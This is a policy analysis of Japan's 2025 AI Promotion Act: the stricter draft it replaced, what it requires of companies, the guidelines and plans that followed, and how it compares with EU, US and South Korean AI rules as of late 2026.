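Fujita and his colleagues wanted to deal with lag by combining a legal framework with detailed guidelines that could change quickly, as in agile governance. They also suggested using generative AI to analyse the guidelines and help update them. Somebody in government would still have to notice when a rule no longer fits, and Kurokawa had found that the health ministry was short of people who could. In 2019 the PMDA began a trial of "horizon scanning", a systematic search for new technologies that may need new rules, but five years later Kurokawa still couldn't tell how much it had helped.

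## What did the 2025 AI law change, and how does Japan now compare with the EU and the US?

The AI Promotion Act of May 2025 gave Japan a cabinet-level headquarters for AI policy and a legal basis for official guidelines, but it imposed almost no new obligations on companies. Fifteen months earlier, lawyers working with the ruling party had drafted a much stricter law, with inspections and penalties for developers of the most powerful models.

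### The stricter law that Japan considered

Four practising lawyers and a law professor wrote the draft as volunteers in a Liberal Democratic Party working group. In *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024), Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues proposed that the state designate certain developers of foundation models, based on the models' size and purpose. A designated developer would have to test its systems in high-risk areas, share information about risks with the government and other companies, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It would also have to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses, tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, publish what its models can and can't do, and support research on social risks.

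The drafters took these seven duties almost directly from voluntary commitments that American companies had made in 2023. Industry would write the detailed standards, which made the plan a form of co-regulation. But developers would report regularly to the state or to a body such as the AI Safety Institute, and officials could inspect their premises. Companies that broke the rules could face fines or criminal punishment, though the drafters did not specify how large the fines would be.

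They described two situations in which guidelines would fail. In the first, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers a powerful model in Japan, and the Japanese government knows nothing about its training data or security. In the second, an American company's model goes badly wrong. The company deals first with the American and European authorities that can compel it to answer, and Japan finds out later and in less detail.

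The Cabinet Office's AI Strategy Team took up the idea more cautiously in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (May 2024). The team favoured soft law for low-risk developers and existing sector laws for medical devices and self-driving cars. For developers of large models, it suggested a possible new law that would set the basic duties and leave the details to a public-private body. It also recorded objections, including the cost of compliance and the difficulty of enforcing rules against developers abroad.

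In July 2024 the government set up a study group on AI rules, which first met on 2 August. It heard from technology companies, a bank, a delivery company, the city of Kobe and several academics. Three of the five drafters sat on the study group or its parent council, but the two panels' interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (February 2025), dropped the designated developers and the penalties. The panels wanted binding rules only for problems that companies' voluntary efforts could not be expected to deal with.

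### Why binding duties gave way

The panels argued that existing law already covered most of the harm AI might do. They listed fourteen risks and found relevant laws for all but one, the loss of human control over artificial general intelligence. But some of the matches are weak. The panels listed the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention for the risk that people kill themselves after becoming absorbed in conversations with an AI, but that act sets public policy and has no safety rules for chatbots.

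They also feared that Japanese companies, which take compliance seriously, would hold back new products if the rules were too strict. That worry is reasonable for broad rules, but it's a weaker argument against a law for a few developers of the largest models, most of whom would probably have been foreign. The panels doubted that size was a good way to identify dangerous models, because some small ones had become very capable, but the drafters had not settled on size as the only criterion.

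Politics probably mattered more. Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer who analyses Japanese policy for CSIS, notes in *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (2025) that Donald Trump had repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI, Europeans were having doubts about their own AI Act, and the Liberal Democratic Party had lost its majority in the October 2024 election. Trump's election in November 2024 might explain the change, since he had promised the repeal during the campaign. The repeal itself came too late to explain it, because the panels had discussed their draft report on 26 December 2024 and Trump didn't repeal the order until 20 January 2025.

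Habuka also says the February and May 2024 documents recommended new regulation of large models. The ruling party's February document did, but the AI Strategy Team's May document recommended only considering whether a law was necessary. The government therefore changed course less than the ruling party did.

According to the government's summary of the bill, 77% of Japanese respondents to a 2023 survey thought AI needed regulation, a higher share than in the United States, Germany or China. Only 13% thought existing rules made AI safe to use. The government gave this anxiety as one reason for a new law. Its other reason was that Japan had fallen behind, with 9% of individuals using generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States. The Act does far more to help Japan catch up than to address the public's concerns.

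### What the Act requires

Parliament passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Most of its 28 articles set out duties for the government. An AI Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and made up of the whole cabinet, drafts a national plan. The state must also support research, share computing facilities and data, and train specialists.

The important provision for companies is Article 7, which covers businesses that develop AI products, provide them or use AI in their work. In the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), these businesses should "endeavor" to become more efficient through AI and "must cooperate" with government measures. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* (2025) describes the second duty as only a duty to endeavour to cooperate, which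 is weaker than the text. The difference may not matter much in practice, because there is no penalty for failing to cooperate.

Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms. Under Article 16, the government collects information, analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice.

Suppose a company sells recruitment software that marks women down. Officials could investigate under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act and ask the company how it trained the system. Article 7 says the company must cooperate, but if it refuses, officials can't fine it or seize its records under the Act. They can advise employers to stop using the software, but employers can ignore the advice. The government would need a different law to force a change. Sex discrimination in hiring is already illegal, so the labour ministry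 could act against those employers under equal opportunity law.

Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer who sat on the study group, defends this division of labour in *AI新法を読み解く* (2025). He argues that AI has too many uses for one set of penalties to fit them all well, and that laws for particular fields, such as those on medical devices or road vehicles, can balance the interests involved more precisely. He therefore rejects the criticism that the Act is ineffective because it has no penalties. But he concedes that some of those laws have not caught up with AI. Others have gaps; medical device law, for example, does not cover chatbots that give only general health information.

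### Can the government name offenders?

Commentators often say that the Act lets the government publish the names of companies that misuse AI. The claim probably dates from January 2025, before the bill reached parliament, when Jiji Press reported in *悪質事業者名を公表* that officials planned to include such a power. Future of Privacy Forum repeated the idea after the Act passed, citing Japanese news reports, and suggested that damage to a company's reputation could be a powerful deterrent.

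The Act does not expressly give the government power to name companies. Article 16 mentions guidance, advice, information and "other necessary measures". Fukuoka thinks the government could use this article to protect the public by naming a malicious company, and he may be right. But Japanese lawmakers have clearly authorised naming as a sanction elsewhere. Article 30 of the Equal Employment Opportunity Act lets the labour minister make it public when an employer ignores an official recommendation. Because the AI Promotion Act is vaguer, a company named under it would have a much stronger argument that the government had exceeded its powers.

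### The guidelines and plans that followed

The headquarters adopted the Appropriateness Guidelines under Article 13 on 19 December 2025. They are non-binding, like the AI Guidelines for Business, but they have a statutory basis and a wider scope, since Article 13 covers research as well as commercial use. The study group had suggested that such guidelines address reducing harmful output, disclosing information about a system's risks and being suitably open about training data.

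Four days later the cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan. Japan's Cabinet Office set it the goal of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Its measures are grouped under faster adoption, stronger development, leadership in AI governance, and continuous social change. Sanae Takaichi, the prime minister at the time, had herself proposed non-binding principles for AI research as communications minister in 2016, and Japan took them to the G7, according to NBR's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*.

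Less than seven months later, the cabinet replaced the plan with a second one, dated 14 July 2026. According to One Asia Lawyers' newsletter *日本の AI 法制* (August 2026), the new plan promises an "active and continuous review" of the system, including the Act itself. The firm treats the present law as transitional. It also warns companies not to assume that they can do nothing, because the two sets of guidelines are now the practical standard of conduct.

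The words "active" and "continuous" don't commit the government to stricter rules. The Act already required a review but set no date, whereas Japan reviews its privacy law every three years. The next version could add duties for advanced models or remove obstacles to using them, and either would fit the promise.

### Who defended the Act, and who had the better objection?

The Foundation appears to have published nothing substantial on the Act. Sudoh gave evidence to the study group on 12 September 2024, in the same session as Google, Microsoft and Meta, but the panel listed him as a professor at Chuo University. He didn't mention the bill in his slides of 21 March 2025, three weeks after the government submitted it. He called for better ways to measure advanced AI and for universities to act as an "agora" where business, civil society, officials, lawyers and workers would debate the technology.

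Habuka gives the fullest defence in English. He has no connection with the Foundation's programmes, but he isn't entirely detached from the policy, since he wrote white papers on agile governance at METI, as he explains in CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*. In CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* (2025), he presents the Act as a cycle in which the government plans, acts, checks the results and improves its measures. A company that causes harm can still face penalties under privacy, copyright or safety law. NBR, another American research organisation, also considers the combination of broad soft law and binding sector rules effective in Japan's legal and cultural setting.

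Habuka also praises the removal of rules that required a human to do a job, such as inspecting a site by eye. By May 2025 the government had revised 7,983 of the 8,162 provisions it had targeted. But he points out that the revisions don't specify how good an AI system must be to replace the inspector, or who is liable if it misses a fault. Companies may hesitate to use AI for such work until somebody answers those questions, so having too few rules can also slow adoption. The study group's argument about innovation mostly left this out.

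Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and their colleagues, who are also outside the Foundation, made the best case against the Act before it existed. The Act gives Japan grounds to ask a foreign developer for information, and Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, advises foreign companies to take the law into account. But a developer that refuses to answer faces no penalty under the Act, and if it has binding duties in the EU or California, it will still give Japan lower priority. Habuka's point about penalties under other laws doesn't answer this objection, because Tonomura's group was worried that the government would find out too late.

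### Japan, Europe and America in late 2026

The EU AI Act still has much greater legal force than Japan's AI law, but some of its most important duties do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

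Habuka says the main difference is when the authorities can step in. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties take effect in December 2027, European authorities will be able to punish a maker of recruitment software for lacking proper risk management, even if the software has harmed nobody. Japanese authorities generally have to wait for a harmful result that breaks some other law.

He attributes part of the difference to culture, suggesting that Japanese people are more comfortable with AI that evaluates humans. But in the survey in the government's summary of the bill, people in Japan were more likely to want regulation than people in the other three countries listed. That is a reason to be cautious about his explanation, since people who were that comfortable would probably not have been the most likely to want regulation.

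The United States is harder to classify because federal and state governments have taken different approaches. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments are voluntary, under an accord the companies signed with Trump in September. But the federal government can also apply pressure in other ways. In June 2026, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions...* (October 2026).

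Several US states have passed binding AI laws. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

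The differences are clearest in the treatment of the most advanced models:

| | What their developers must do | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Cooperate with government measures | None under the AI Promotion Act |
| EU | Evaluate models, secure them, report serious incidents and disclose information about training data | Up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
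| US federal government | Nothing under a general AI law; six companies have made voluntary commitments | None under the accord |
| California | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days | Fines |
| New York, from 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation |

The EU's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the postponement doesn't cover them. The duties are heaviest for models that pose "systemic risk", which the EU presumes when training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Japan's study group had doubted this kind of threshold. California and New York also use one, ten times higher, and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

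The February 2024 drafters' fear that Japan would be the exception looks better founded now than it did in early 2025, when the US federal government was abandoning its own rules. If an American model causes a serious accident in 2027, its developer may have to report it to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. The AI Promotion Act sets no deadline for reporting it to the Japanese government, although Japanese privacy or device law might if the accident involved leaked personal data or a medical product.

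### Have EU-style rules spread?

In October 2024, Fujita's team at the Foundation warned that the EU's AI Act might influence rules around the world, as the EU's data protection law had, but the Act hasn't had that effect in Japan. The government considered European and American duties for large models, then passed a law with none of them and tied its guidelines to international norms such as the Hiroshima AI Process.

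South Korea is the best evidence in the team's favour. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and energy, including risk management and human oversight, much like the European model. But it bans no uses of AI, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The EU can fine a company up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* (2025) reported that the Korean government also planned a period of guidance before imposing any fines.

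The American state laws are binding, but they don't sort all AI by risk as the EU does. They focus on a few large developers and on disclosure, so they are closer to the law Japan considered in February 2024.

Companies could still spread European rules by building one product for every market. The EU AI Act applies to foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025) sets out. But a Japanese company that exports diagnostic software to Germany has no high-risk duties under the Act yet, so it has few European requirements to apply to its products in Japan. Fujita's team wrote only that the Act might spread European rules abroad. So far, most governments have not adopted those rules, and whether companies spread them will depend on what they do as the 2027 and 2028 deadlines approach.
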